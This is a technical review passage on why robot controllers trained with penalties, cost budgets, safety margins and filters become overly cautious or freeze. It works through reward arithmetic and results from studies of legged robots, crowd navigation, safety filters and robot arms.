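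$$r = \exp\left(-\frac{(v - v_{\text{cmd}})^2}{0.25}\right)$$

He and colleagues use it, with the same 0.25, for one of their policies. If the command is 0.5 m/s and the robot stands still, the error is 0.5 m/s and the reward is $e^{-1}$, or 0.37. A robot that walks within about 0.11 m/s of the command gets 0.95. If walking also incurs 0.65 in penalties, for things such as effort, tilting and risky footholds, the walking robot's total is 0.30, so training favors standing still. The lower the commanded speed, the smaller the penalties needed to make standing still score higher than walking.

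| Commanded speed | Reward for standing still | Penalties at which a walker earning 0.95 does no better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s | 0.96 | none needed |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.02 | 0.93 |

A narrower reward curve would reward standing still less, but it would also give an untrained policy almost nothing to learn from. If the designer replaced 0.25 with 0.01, a robot commanded to walk at 0.5 m/s would receive almost no reward at any speed below 0.3 m/s, so its first clumsy steps would not noticeably increase its reward.

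Designers therefore often add a penalty for standing still, like the "Don't wait" term in *CoRe-MoE*, the 2026 humanoid study. That penalty is a quarter of the maximum reward for matching the commanded velocity. In the example, it would cut the standing robot's score from 0.37 to 0.12, below the walker's 0.30. But the penalty no longer applies once the robot passes a minimum speed. If that minimum is just under 0.1 m/s, a robot moving at 0.1 m/s earns 0.53 before its own penalties, and it outscores the walker unless those penalties exceed 0.23. The term could therefore teach a robot that would have stood still to move very slowly.

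*CoRe-MoE* compares versions of the policy with parts of the network removed, but none without this penalty, so the penalty's separate effect is unknown. The finished policy was not overly cautious, even though the reward also included heavy penalties for bad footholds. It ran a physical Unitree G1 outdoors at up to 2.5 m/s.

He and colleagues reward their fast policy mainly for reaching the goal. The two largest rewards depend on how close the robot is to the goal during the last second or two of the trial, and a robot that has stopped 5 m short receives 14% of one and 1% of the other. They also penalize stalling, but only if the robot is standing more than 2 m from the goal and facing at least 105 degrees away from it. A robot that stops in front of an obstacle with the goal straight ahead avoids this penalty but loses the reward for speed.

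### What a cost budget did to a fast quadruped

*Agile But Safe* (He et al.) also measures how much the Lagrangian method can slow a robot. The researchers trained controllers for the Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot, to run to a goal among obstacles. Their "agile" policy has a collision penalty but no cost budget. Their Lagrangian baseline has the same task and rewards, plus a constraint. They trained each in a nominal version, an aggressive version with the speed reward doubled, and a conservative version with it halved. They tested three training runs of each in simulation, over 10,000 random episodes, with eight obstacles packed into a much smaller area than in training.

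| Controller | Version | Success | Collision | Timeout | Average speed when successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agile policy alone | aggressive | 73.3% | 26.1% | 0.6% | 2.55 m/s |
| | nominal | 77.3% | 21.7% | 1.0% | 2.39 m/s |
| | conservative | 83.2% | 15.5% | 1.3% | 2.04 m/s |
| Lagrangian baseline | aggressive | 82.5% | 10.9% | 6.6% | 1.69 m/s |
| | nominal | 77.4% | 9.1% | 13.5% | 1.41 m/s |
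| | conservative | 49.1% | 7.4% | 43.5% | 1.12 m/s |
| Agile policy with recovery policy | aggressive | 78.9% | 4.4% | 16.7% | 2.15 m/s |
| | nominal | 79.1% | 5.7% | 15.2% | 2.08 m/s |
| | conservative | 85.8% | 2.9% | 11.3% | 1.87 m/s |

At the nominal setting, the constraint cut collisions by more than half and speed by 41%. Without the constraint, halving the speed reward made the robot safer and somewhat slower, and timeouts stayed near 1%. With the constraint, the same change prevented fewer than two collisions and added thirty timeouts in every hundred runs. When the reward for speed is small and collisions count against a limit, not reaching the goal becomes an acceptable result.

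The speeds in the table understate the loss because they cover only successful runs, so robots that never arrived do not lower the average. The nominal baseline's timeout rate has a standard deviation of 13.0 percentage points over its three training runs, about as large as the rate itself. Identical settings evidently produced some robots that hesitated a lot and others that hardly did, which suggests that chance variation in training matters as well as the objective.

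### Caution only where the robot needs it

The last three rows of the table come from the full system, which keeps the agile policy and uses separate networks for safety. He and colleagues ran the agile policy for 200,000 simulated episodes and used the recordings to train a network to predict whether it would reach its goal without a collision. The network's inputs are the robot's velocity, the position of the goal and the distances to obstacles in 11 directions. The agile policy controls the robot until the prediction becomes worse than a set threshold. The system then searches the body velocities that the network rates as safe for the one that takes the robot closest to the goal. A recovery policy, trained to reach a commanded velocity quickly, takes over until the danger has passed.

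The Lagrangian baseline has to move cautiously everywhere, while this system can run fast in the open and slow down in tight places. At the nominal setting, it was 48% faster than the baseline and collided less often. Compared with the agile policy alone, it was 13% slower, but its collision rate was 5.7% instead of 21.7%.

However, success rose by less than two points. Timeouts rose from 1.0% to 15.2%, so most of the runs that would have ended in a collision now ended with the robot stuck. Getting stuck is usually better than crashing at 2 m/s. He and colleagues attribute the timeouts to dense obstacles that form a dead end, and suggest giving the robot a memory or a rough hint about the route.

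Adding the same protection to the Lagrangian baseline made the hesitation worse, so safety measures that are each reasonable alone can make a robot too cautious when combined. Collisions fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, but success fell from 77.4% to 70.5% and speed to 1.22 m/s. Since every run ends in success, collision or timeout, timeouts must have roughly doubled, to about 27%.

The researchers tested the physical Go1 in a dim corridor, a furnished hall and a playground. The full system succeeded in 9 or 10 of 10 runs at each site. As in simulation, the agile policy alone was the fastest but collided more, and the Lagrangian baseline was safer than the agile policy but slower and less safe than the full system. The slowdown learned from the constraint therefore carried over to hardware, at least in these thirty runs per controller.

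Some of the speed lost on the real robot had nothing to do with constraints. The agile policy peaked at 4.0 m/s in simulation and 3.1 m/s on the Go1, a 22% drop. A policy trained with an earlier reward design, which rewarded following speed commands, peaked at 4.1 m/s in simulation and 2.5 m/s on the robot, a 39% drop. Neither policy has a cost budget, and neither was trained to be especially careful.

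### Ending the trial at a violation

A designer can also enforce a limit by ending the simulated trial when the robot exceeds that limit. In *Reactive Stepping for Humanoid Robots using Reinforcement Learning*, Duburcq, Schramm and colleagues (2022) trained Atalante, a walking exoskeleton for people with disabilities, to keep its balance when pushed. Among other conditions, a trial ended if the pelvis dropped or tilted too far, if the feet came within 2 cm of each other, if a joint hit its mechanical stop too fast, or if the motors drew more than 3 kW.

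Each of these violations, like a fall, makes the robot lose the reward it could still have earned. Because the pushes are random, a policy can reliably avoid this loss only by keeping some distance from every limit. Duburcq and colleagues argue that training therefore makes the policy risk-averse, provided the reward is always positive.

The size of the forfeit also does not depend on how much harm the robot causes. A robot that earns 1 point per second and has 30 seconds left loses 30 points whether it falls on its user or its motors briefly draw too much power.

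If the total reward can be negative, the incentive reverses, and a robot that loses 0.2 points per second scores best by breaking a limit at once to end the trial. Duburcq and colleagues warn that policies tend to learn to do this. A constant bonus for staying upright prevents it but also makes the robot more timid, as the "alive" bonus did in the stopping example.

The exoskeleton team also ran into this timidity. They report that rewarding the robot for returning to its normal posture was not effective, because the policy got more reward overall by anticipating the next push, even though it got less in the meantime. To counter this, they added another termination condition that ended the trial unless the joints came back close to the normal posture at least once every four seconds. They also let the joints touch their mechanical stops at low speed. They argue that a complete ban would force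 the robot to keep such wide safety margins that it would balance less well, and that avoiding a fall matters more than avoiding that contact.

How much these safety conditions reduce performance is unclear. In simulation, the policy withstood pushes of about 190 newton-seconds at the pelvis, compared with 240 for a simulated humanoid of similar weight in earlier work. The team attributes the gap to both its robot's weaker motors and the safety conditions. The researchers also pushed and kicked real exoskeletons and described what happened, but did not count successes.

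### Penalties that begin inside the limit

A penalty that starts only at the limit comes too late, so designers often start it earlier. Kiemel and Kröger (2021), in *Learning Robot Trajectories subject to Kinematic Joint Constraints*, measured the resulting loss of performance in a simulated seven-joint KUKA arm. The task was to keep all the joints moving as fast as possible within their position and speed limits, and the best possible average speed was about 0.92 of the maximum.

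With a "soft" penalty, which reduced the reward gradually once a joint passed 50% of its maximum position or speed, the arm averaged 0.51 and still broke a limit in 8.0% of its movements. With a "hard" penalty, which set the reward to zero only when the arm broke a limit, it averaged 0.71 and broke a limit in 52.7% of movements. The researchers' own method averaged 0.91 with no violations. At each decision, it calculates which joint accelerations would let the arm stay within its limits from then on, and lets the network choose only among those.

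These figures are for a network making 240 decisions per second. At 20 decisions per second, the soft penalty gave 0.44 and the researchers' method 0.88, so the arm again moved at about half the speed with the soft penalty. The loss would be smaller on most tasks, because this one rewards working right next to the limits. The comparison was entirely in simulation. The researchers transferred a policy for balancing a ball on a plate to a real arm, but that trial did not involve the penalties.

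The soft penalty made the arm slow and unsafe because it discouraged harmless movements without ruling out harmful ones. The alternative requires knowing exactly where the limit is and how the joint will respond, which is feasible for the joints of an industrial arm. The designer lacks that knowledge for a collision with an object the robot sees poorly.

### Charging for what the simulators disagree about

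A policy can also meet its budget in simulation and exceed it on the robot. In a small example from As and colleagues, a robot chooses between two actions, one of which leads to a costly state with probability $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon$ in every simulated world and $\tfrac12 + 2\varepsilon$ in reality. If the designer sets the budget at exactly the simulated cost, the policy satisfies it in every simulation and violates it on the robot, however small $\varepsilon$ is. Randomizing over the simulated worlds doesn't help, because none of them has the real probability.

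SPiDR, short for "Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization", charges the policy extra for entering situations in which the simulation may be wrong. At each training step, the simulator computes the next state as usual. It also computes the next state from the same starting point and the same action in several other simulated worlds with different physics. The variance among these predictions, added up over all the components of the state, is the disagreement $v(s,a)$. Training then uses the penalized cost

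$$\tilde{c}(s,a) = c(s,a) + \lambda\, v(s,a)$$

with the same budget as before. The number $\lambda$ sets how pessimistic the training is. The designer picks it, whereas the Lagrangian multiplier adjusts itself.

The safety theorem behind this starts from a bound. The real cost of a policy is at most its average simulated cost plus a term for the simulator's errors:

$$J_c^{\text{real}}(\pi) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[J_c^{\xi}(\pi)\big] + \frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_W\big]$$

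$D_W$ is the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real next states. $L_C$ measures how sharply future cost can change when the state changes slightly, and the discount factor $\gamma$ accounts for errors accumulating over time. At $\gamma = 0.99$, $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is 99, so small errors have a large effect. If the penalty is at least as large as the simulator's worst error term in every situation, then any policy that keeps the penalized cost within the limit also keeps the cost on the real robot within it.

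Computing the real error requires data from the robot, so SPiDR uses the simulators' disagreement as a substitute. As and colleagues prove that the substitution works with high probability if the real robot's physics are close to the average simulated physics, the range of simulated worlds is not too wide, and the simulators always disagree at least a little. The theorem also assumes that some policy can meet the penalized budget.

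The simulators don't disagree about an error they all share, and the theory covers such errors only by assuming that they are small. Even so, in one simulated test, As and colleagues trained a car with a simple model that ignored tyre forces, then drove it in a more detailed simulator that included them, and only SPiDR kept to the budget of the methods they compared. A plausible reason is that the simulators disagree most about fast driving, so SPiDR drives more slowly, which also makes the car less sensitive to tyre forces.

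### A safe route that the budget rules out

As and colleagues acknowledge that this penalty may lead the robot to avoid high-reward regions "that are in reality safe but uncertain in simulation". Suppose a route to the goal has a true cost of 2 and a total disagreement of 0.5, that $\lambda$ is 10, and that the budget is 5. The penalized cost is $2 + 10 \times 0.5 = 7$, so the route is ruled out in training although its true cost is well within the budget. It would be allowed only if $\lambda$ were 6 or less.

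A detour with a true cost of 3 and a disagreement of 0.1 has a penalized cost of 4, so training accepts it, and the robot takes a longer route that is also more dangerous. Standing still has no cost and usually little disagreement, so it remains available.

In some tasks, the penalty applies to movement itself. As and colleagues mapped the disagreement for a simulated cart that has to swing up a pole and balance it. The disagreement grew with the force of the action and peaked when the pole was nearly upright, where the task requires it to be. Training had varied only the strength of the cart's motor, which makes no difference when the motor applies no force, so a passive cart would have incurred no extra penalty.

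### SPiDR on a race car and a quadruped

In tests by As and colleagues on two physical robots, SPiDR stayed within the safety budget on both a remote-controlled race car (five trials) and a Unitree Go1 (ten trials). Ordinary domain randomization stayed within the budget in simulation but clearly exceeded it on both robots.

The race car had to reach a goal position while avoiding obstacles. SPiDR's policies drove more slowly than policies trained with ordinary randomization and scored better on the task itself, because the other policies often overshot the goal. The extra caution was therefore not over-conservatism here. But the result depends on the task rewarding the car for stopping in the right place, and it might have been different in a lap race.

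On the Go1, the cost was 1 for every time step in which any joint moved beyond 75% of its limit. The researchers chose this tighter limit because the legs can strike each other before a joint reaches its real one. SPiDR's policies completed every trial without falling. Their reward dropped from simulation to hardware by about as much as that of policies trained with ordinary randomization. As and colleagues conclude that the method was not overly conservative.

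The evidence for that conclusion is limited, because the forward commands never exceeded 0.45 m/s. Domain randomization slowed the Laikago quadruped at its top speed, around 1 m/s, and a walking test at less than half that speed would probably not have shown the slowdown.

The third method tested on the Go1 was RAMU, a safe-training algorithm by Queeney and Benosman that builds pessimism about the physics into its estimates of future reward and cost. The robot followed the commands in 12 ± 4.8% of trials and fell in the rest, so a pessimistic training objective evidently does not guarantee a cautious robot. As and colleagues think this happened mainly because RAMU trains in a single simulated world without domain randomization, and they suggest that combining RAMU with domain randomization might work better.

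The procedure for choosing $\lambda$ is to measure the typical disagreement in simulation, start with a value large enough to make the added penalty about as big as the cost itself, and then lower it in trials on the real machine until the measured cost comes close to the budget. If the starting value is large enough, the first deployment is safe without any real-world data. The later trials recover performance, so some of the final policy's speed comes from hardware testing. For the car, the researchers tried values from 45 to 65, and 45 satisfied the constraint with good performance.

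As and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy, ordinary randomization with a stricter cost budget of 7.5 or zero in simulation. This lowered the cost on the real car but did not bring it within the limit. With a budget of zero, the Lagrangian-style solver never found a policy that satisfied the constraint, even in training. They add that a stricter budget applies the same pessimism everywhere, including in situations the simulator models well, so the robot gives up performance where it gains no safety.

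## Freezing at obstacles, in doorways and among people

Penalties and cost budgets make a robot cautious during training, but it can also freeze because of problems that arise while it is running, even if training did little to make it cautious. Its planner may find no route that counts as safe, its safety margins may rule out a gap that is physically wide enough, or a safety filter may cancel every command that would move it forward.

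### When every path looks unsafe

A planner is a program that searches for a path using a map, sensor readings and explicit rules about what counts as safe. In 2010, Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described a way planners fail in crowds, which they called the freezing robot problem. Trautman's doctoral thesis, *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (2013), defines it as the situation in which the surroundings become so complex that the planner classes every forward path as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres. He adds that a feasible path typically exists.

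A robot may freeze because its planner's predictions of where people will go can spread until they cover the whole floor. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) calls this the "uncertainty explosion". Suppose, with made-up numbers, that two people walk towards a robot down a corridor 4 m wide, one centred 1 m from each wall. The robot and both people are 0.5 m wide, so there is 1.5 m of clear floor between the people. The planner keeps the robot out of a margin of two standard deviations of prediction error on each side of each person, and the standard deviation grows by 0.1 m for every second the planner looks ahead.

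If the robot will meet two people in one second, the planner computes a gap of 1.1 m between them. If the meeting is 2.5 seconds away, the computed gap is 0.5 m, the width of the robot, and beyond that the robot no longer fits. The spaces beside the walls become too narrow at even shorter times. If the people walk at 1 m/s and the robot drives at 0.5 m/s, the planner treats the corridor as blocked whenever the people are more than 3.75 m away, although the real gap is three times as wide as the robot. With only two people, the robot would start moving again as they came closer. In a steady stream of people, another pair is always further off, so the robot might never move.

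A planner can avoid this by accepting more risk in the distant future. *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (Shen, Ou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 works, describes a 2017 planner that does so. If the planner in the corridor allowed only one standard deviation for distant meetings, the gap would stay open out to 5 seconds, giving the robot time to predict again from closer up. The survey still lists the freezing robot problem among the field's main challenges and warns that risk-aware planners may become overly conservative when predictions are uncertain.

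In their abstract, reproduced in the robotics blog post *Lab Meeting November 15, 2010 (fish60)* (fish60, 2010), Trautman and Krause report that predictive uncertainty has "little to do with" the freezing problem. Fan and colleagues explain that even a planner that knew exactly where everyone was going would freeze if it did not expect people to make room.

Suppose four people walk abreast down the same corridor, 1 m apart from centre to centre. The gaps between them are 0.5 m, so a planner with perfect predictions finds no way through for a robot 0.5 m wide. If the two people in the middle each moved 15 cm aside, the gap would be 0.8 m. People routinely do this for each other, but the planner assumes they won't change their paths in response to the robot. Better predictions therefore wouldn't help here, though they would solve the two-person case.

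Trautman and Krause therefore recommended modelling cooperation, which means predicting the robot's path and the people's paths together. They tested this with Ma and Murray in *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2013), which reports 488 completed runs. At densities near one person per square metre, their best cooperative planner did about as well as human operators steering the robot remotely. A planner that did not model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the cooperative one. A robot that does not expect people to make room may swerve dangerously as well as freeze.

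The same experiments tested a planner based on the widely used dynamic-window method. It lists the speeds and turning rates the robot can reach in the next moment, discards those that would not let it stop before hitting something, and picks the best of the rest. The planner failed at densities above 0.55 people per square metre.

A robot could also predict where it will get boxed in and steer around that zone. If two groups of people are converging and the gap between them will be 0.6 m wide when the robot arrives, a robot that needs 0.7 m should go around. This depends on the same predictions as before, so a planner that ignores cooperation would mark too many places as freezing zones and send the robot on needless detours.

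### Creeping as well as stopping

Sun, Trautman and Murphey (2024), in *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch*, argue that most researchers read the 2010 definition as covering only the extreme case, in which the crowd is so dense that the robot stops completely. They also count slower forms of the failure, such as an autonomous car creeping across an intersection. Citing the earlier crowd experiments, they put complete stopping at 0.55 people per square metre but report a threefold loss of performance between 0.2 and 0.55, which is four to eleven people in a room 4 m by 5 m. They do not say which measure of performance fell.

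Counting only stopped robots would miss the loss at these lower densities. However, Sun and colleagues' category is broader than over-caution, because it also includes robots that push into a stream of pedestrians too quickly.

They trace the problem to robots misjudging how willing people are to share space, and illustrate it with a robot and a pedestrian approaching a door from opposite sides, with room for both to pass. If the planner predicts the pedestrian's path first and then plans the robot's, it expects the pedestrian to walk straight through the middle, so the robot dodges out of the way. If it computes both paths together but assumes that the pedestrian is as flexible at the door as in open space, it predicts that the pedestrian will slow down and then dash through, and it plans an equally aggressive path for the robot. When the planner lets both parties' flexibility change as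 they near the door, both pass at once without trouble. These results come from calculations, without tests on a physical robot.

### How a margin closes a doorway

A robot can also fail to get through an empty doorway. If the doorway has width $W$ and the robot has width $w$, a safety margin $m$ on each side leaves a way through only if

$$m \le \frac{W - w}{2}$$

A robot 0.5 m wide has 0.2 m to spare on each side of a 0.9 m doorway. Its planner can find a path through with a safety margin of 0.05 m on each side, but not with a margin of 0.25 m.

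A margin that works in simulation may need to be larger on the real robot. Many simulators give the robot perfect distance readings and its exact position, so 0.05 m may be plenty. On hardware, the laser scanner's readings scatter, and the robot has to estimate its position on the map (localization). Suppose the readings have a standard deviation of 0.05 m. If the designer allows three standard deviations, or 0.15 m, and adds 0.10 m for localization error, the margin becomes 0.25 m, and the robot treats the doorway as too narrow to pass through.

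The designer could instead treat the two errors as independent and combine them as $\sqrt{0.15^2 + 0.10^2}$, which is 0.18 m. The doorway is then passable, but the robot's centre has to stay within 2 cm of the middle line. A robot that steers less accurately would repeatedly violate its margin at the entrance, back off and try again.

The shape a planner uses to represent the robot can add a hidden margin. The Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, is 0.80 m long and 0.41 m wide. Some planners treat a robot as a circle, and a circle big enough to contain the Go2 is 0.90 m across, as wide as the doorway. Yet the robot has almost 25 cm to spare on each side when it walks straight ahead. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *FlashNav* by checking collisions against the robot's true outline. They also built an F-shaped robot, for which even a rectangle would count empty space as part of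 the body.

Localization error can also stop a robot directly. Fan and colleagues simulated a small wheeled robot in a crowded corridor, supermarket and airport, and counted it as frozen if its forward speed stayed below 0.2 m/s for ten seconds. With a dynamic-window planner, it froze in 65% to 84% of runs. People blocked the scanner's view of the walls, and when the robot's position estimate became unreliable, it turned on the spot to look for landmarks. Turning this way works in a quiet building, but in a moving crowd the robot kept turning and never resumed driving forward.

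When Fan and colleagues replaced the dynamic-window planner with a learned policy, freezing fell to between 5% and 17% of runs. This is partly an artefact of the scoring, which counted each run as only one of frozen, lost or successful. The learned policy got lost in 63% to 86% of runs, so many robots that might have frozen later had already been counted as lost. After the team added a routine that steers the robot towards places with distinctive landmarks, the robot reached the goal in 61% to 68% of runs, but its freezing rate in the airport rose from 5% to 28%. The team then tested the system on a physical robot in a canteen at mealtime and reported that it did not freeze, but did not give the number of runs.

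### How a safety filter can hold a robot still

A safety filter, which changes a policy's commands only as much as its safety rule requires, can trap a robot even when the sensors are perfect and nobody else is around. Suppose a wall runs along the line $y = 0$, and a robot starts at $(1, 2)$, in metres, with its goal on the other side at $(0, -3)$. The policy commands the velocity $-(x,\, y+3)$, which points straight at the goal. The filter requires the $y$-velocity to be at least $-y$, so the robot may approach the wall at up to 2 m/s from 2 m away and at up to 10 cm/s from 10 cm away.

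The policy always commands a $y$-velocity that is 3 m/s too fast towards the wall, so the filter always replaces it with $-y$. It leaves the $x$-velocity alone. The robot therefore moves according to

$$\dot{x} = -x, \qquad \dot{y} = -y$$

which gives $x = e^{-t}$ and $y = 2e^{-t}$. After three seconds the robot is at about $(0.05, 0.10)$, and it gets ever closer to $(0, 0)$. There the policy commands $(0, -3)$, the filter turns this into $(0, 0)$, and the robot stays where it is.

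If the wall has no end, stopping is correct, because the robot cannot reach the goal. If the wall ends 2 m to the side, the robot still stays put, and if something nudges it 10 cm sideways, the policy brings it back. To get around the wall, it would first have to move from 3 m away from the goal to 3.6 m away, at $(2, 0)$. A looser rule, such as a $y$-velocity of at least $-5y$, would let the robot approach the wall faster, but it would still get stuck in the same place.

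A learned policy without memory can get stuck in the same way. Once the robot stops, its observations no longer change, so the network keeps sending the same command and the filter keeps cancelling it. If the filter was absent during training, the network has also had no chance to learn how to respond.

Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, worked out when such resting points occur. They studied a common type of controller that solves a small optimization problem at every moment, with a safety rule like the one in the wall example and a rule that the robot must make progress towards the goal. The controller must obey the safety rule but can break the progress rule for a penalty, because otherwise the problem might have no solution. When the two rules conflict, the controller can therefore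 give up progress completely.

The researchers' example has a round obstacle of radius 1.5 centred at $(0, 3)$, with the goal at $(0, 0)$. The controller measures progress by how much it reduces

$$V(x, y) = 3x^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}y^2$$

so it weights sideways error six times as heavily as forward error. In simulation, a robot that started at $(4, 4)$ never reached the goal, although a straight line from there to the goal misses the obstacle by about 0.6. The controller corrected the heavily weighted sideways error, which brought the robot above the obstacle, and it came to rest against the top, at $(0, 4.5)$.

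To see why it stays there, suppose the robot slides a small distance $s$ sideways along the obstacle. Its height drops to about $4.5 - s^2/3$, and $V$ becomes approximately

$$3s^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(4.5 - \tfrac{s^2}{3}\right)^2 \approx 10.1 + 1.5\,s^2$$

Sliding either way makes $V$ larger, so the controller pushes the robot back to the top. If the controller weighted both errors equally, with $V = \tfrac12 x^2 + \tfrac12 y^2$, the same calculation would give $10.1 - s^2$, and the slightest disturbance would send the robot around the obstacle to the goal. In general, the robot gets trapped where $V$ curves more sharply than the obstacle. A flat wall doesn't curve, so it traps the robot whenever the weight on sideways error is positive.

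Because these resting points are stable, sensor noise or a small push will not free a real robot from one. Reis and colleagues tested their examples only in numerical simulation, so their results do not show how often physical robots get stuck this way.

To fix this, they propose rotating $V$ around the goal as the robot nears the obstacle, so that sliding sideways counts as progress. They prove that under certain conditions this leaves no resting points on the obstacle's boundary, and in their simulations every robot that had previously got stuck reached the goal. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) extends the analysis by locating all possible resting points for a broad class of systems, and proposes another modified controller.

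A simpler remedy is to give the robot a temporary goal from a route planner. If the robot at $(0, 0)$ received the goal $(3, 1)$, the policy would command the velocity $(3, 1)$, which the filter allows, and the robot would start moving around the end of the wall. This works only if the robot has a map or other information about where the wall ends.

### Learned navigation on physical robots

In *NavRep*, Dugas, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained navigation policies in simulation and ran one of them on Pepper, a wheeled service robot, among people and furniture. The robot patrolled between several points, repeating each sequence three times, and reached every goal. But it hesitated at narrow, passable gaps, oscillating around the entrance before going through, and once oscillated for several seconds in front of an obstacle before passing it on one side. The 100% success rate doesn't reflect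 this hesitation, and the researchers did not report how much time it added.

They attribute the problems partly to the robot's inertia and sensor noise, which the training simulator did not model, and suspect further unknown causes. Inertia and noise are both plausible causes. A robot that keeps moving briefly after a stop command will overshoot, and near a door frame the policy will then correct in the other direction. But they did not retrain the policy with inertia and noise to check.

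Part of the reluctance probably existed before the transfer. In simulated tests, Dugas and colleagues had seen their policies get stuck in narrow spaces, and they suggested changing the reward. The reward deducted a point for every time step in which the robot was within 0.2 m of an obstacle. A robot 0.5 m wide in the middle of a 0.9 m doorway is exactly 0.2 m from both sides, so it loses points if it drifts towards either one. If the crossing takes two seconds and each time step lasts 0.2 seconds, the robot can lose up to 10 points, while moving a metre closer to the goal earns about 1. The 100 points for reaching the goal make the crossing worthwhile, but only if the network correctly estimates that the robot is likely to get there.

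Classical controllers hesitate on hardware too. *Residual Reactive Navigation* (Rana, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) and *Zero-Shot Uncertainty-Aware Deployment of Simulation Trained Policies on Real-World Robots* (Rana, Haviland and colleagues, 2021), two studies from the Queensland University of Technology, tested a controller that steers as if the goal attracted the robot and obstacles repelled it. They ran it on wheeled robots in cluttered offices, alone and in combination with a policy trained in simulation. Between two obstacles, the repulsion from each side alternately dominates, and the robot oscillates.

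| Study and route | Classical controller alone | Combined with learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, clutter and people | 34.6 m in 256 s | 35.6 m in 211 s |
| 2019, narrow corridor | 32.5 m in 422 s | 46.3 m in 223 s |
| 2021, clutter and people | 42.3 m in 274 s | 41.2 m in 135 s |
| 2021, narrow corridors | 35.3 m in 277 s | 30.4 m in 117 s |

In both studies, the researchers capped the robot's speed at 0.25 m/s. The 2019 corridor route would take 130 seconds at that speed, but the classical controller took more than three times as long. Learned policies acting alone failed on all four routes because they collided.

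The 2021 combination averages the two controllers' commands and gives more weight to the one with the lower variance. If the learned policy commands 0.25 m/s with a variance of 0.01, and the classical controller commands 0.05 m/s with a variance of 0.04, the robot drives at 0.21 m/s. If the variances are swapped, it drives at 0.09 m/s. The researchers estimate the learned policy's variance by training several networks and measuring how much they disagree, so the robot falls back on the slow, reliable controller mainly in situations unlike those in training.

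The evidence is only one reported time per route. The two 2021 times for the combination also imply average speeds of 0.31 and 0.26 m/s, which are above the stated cap, so the distances, times and cap cannot all be exact. The combination was still probably faster, because the difference is large.

These results, like the simulated comparison among pedestrians in *Robot Navigation in Constrained Pedestrian Environments using Reinforcement Learning* (2020), fit a common view that classical planners are slow or get stuck and learned policies crash. A more recent comparison by Wang and colleagues fits this view less well. They tested their policies in the BARN benchmark, a set of highly cluttered simulated environments, and listed them beside earlier methods. Each method made 300 attempts with a simulated wheeled robot.

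| Method | Type | Given a route? | Success | Collision | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic window | classical | yes | 46.0% | 37.0% | 17.0% |
| E-Band | classical | yes | 57.7% | 9.7% | 32.6% |
| End-to-end baseline | learned | no | 65.3% | 33.7% | 1.0% |
| DRL-VO | learned | yes | 81.0% | 19.0% | 0.0% |
| DRL-DCLP | learned | no | 71.5% | 9.0% | 19.5% |
| DRL-DCLPv2 | learned | yes | 88.0% | 6.3% | 5.7% |
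| FlashNav | learned | no | 80.3% | 11.0% | 8.7% |
| FlashNav v2 | learned | yes | 94.0% | 6.0% | 0.0% |

The learned policies timed out in 0% to 19.5% of attempts, so learning does not in itself prevent freezing. The policy with the most timeouts, DRL-DCLP, timed out more often than the dynamic-window planner but collided far less often. Two of the policies with few timeouts, the end-to-end baseline and DRL-VO, had high collision rates.

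Following a route seems to help learned policies. FlashNav's timeouts fell from 8.7% to zero when the robot followed a route with its next target at least 2 m ahead, and its collisions fell too. This suggests that many of the timeouts happened at dead ends like the one behind the wall in the filter example. The two classical planners also had a route and still timed out often, so a route isn't enough if the planner cannot find a way through the next few metres.

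Even the best policy drove under a hand-written rule that halved its top speed, from 2 m/s to 1 m/s, whenever an obstacle was within 2.2 m. Wang and colleagues added the rule to reduce the risk from delayed commands. In a cluttered environment, an obstacle is that close most of the time. The benchmark's score did not penalize the slowdown, because it gives full marks to a robot that averages half its top speed.

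Wang and colleagues also ran their policies without further training on four physical robots: a small wheeled robot, the Go2, a humanoid called the K1, and the F-shaped robot. Each reached its goal in all five trials in a furnished room. The researchers report that the robots also reached their goals when pedestrians stepped into their way, but not how many times they tested this. They give no travel times for the physical runs, so the robots may have hesitated as Pepper did. Five successes are also weak evidence that a robot does not freeze, since one that froze in a fifth of its runs would still complete five in a row about a third of the time.

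## Hesitation and refusal in robot arms and language-driven robots

A mobile robot can usually do its job without touching anything, so its designers can treat contact as a mistake. A robot arm has to touch a cup to lift it and press a plug against a socket to insert it. A penalty on contact, force or fast motion therefore also reduces the arm's reward for succeeding.

### When the task is to touch something

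Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an arm earns 10 points for inserting a peg, loses 1 point for touching the surface around the hole, and earns nothing for waiting. If every attempt involves a touch and succeeds with probability $p$, an attempt earns $10p - 1$ points on average, which is better than waiting only when $p$ is above 10%. An untrained policy that succeeds once in fifty attempts loses an average of 0.8 points per attempt. Training therefore teaches it to avoid the hole, so it stops practicing insertion, even though an arm that succeeded nine times in ten would average 8 points per attempt.

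This is a version of the standing-still solution from constrained training, but an arm can stop partway through the task, and where it stops depends on the penalty. A penalty on any contact would leave the arm hovering above the object. A penalty on grip force might leave the fingers around the object without ever closing, and a penalty on pushing force might make the arm back away from the socket at first touch.

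Varied physics can make this worse. Two fingers that each squeeze with force $N$ can hold an object of mass $m$ if

$$2\mu N \ge mg$$

Holding a half-kilogram object takes a grip of 4.1 newtons at a friction coefficient of 0.6, but 12.3 newtons at 0.2. Suppose the designer varies friction from 0.2 to 1.0 in simulation and caps the grip at 5 newtons to protect fragile objects. The arm can then hold the object in 64% of the simulated worlds. If a lift earns 10 points and a drop loses 20, trying to lift loses 0.9 points on average, so the arm learns to leave the object on the table. If the real friction is 0.6, a 5-newton grip would hold the object every time. Removing the cap would let the arm grip hard enough in every simulated world. Alternatively, the designer could keep the cap and vary friction only from 0.5 to 0.7, where 5 newtons is always enough.

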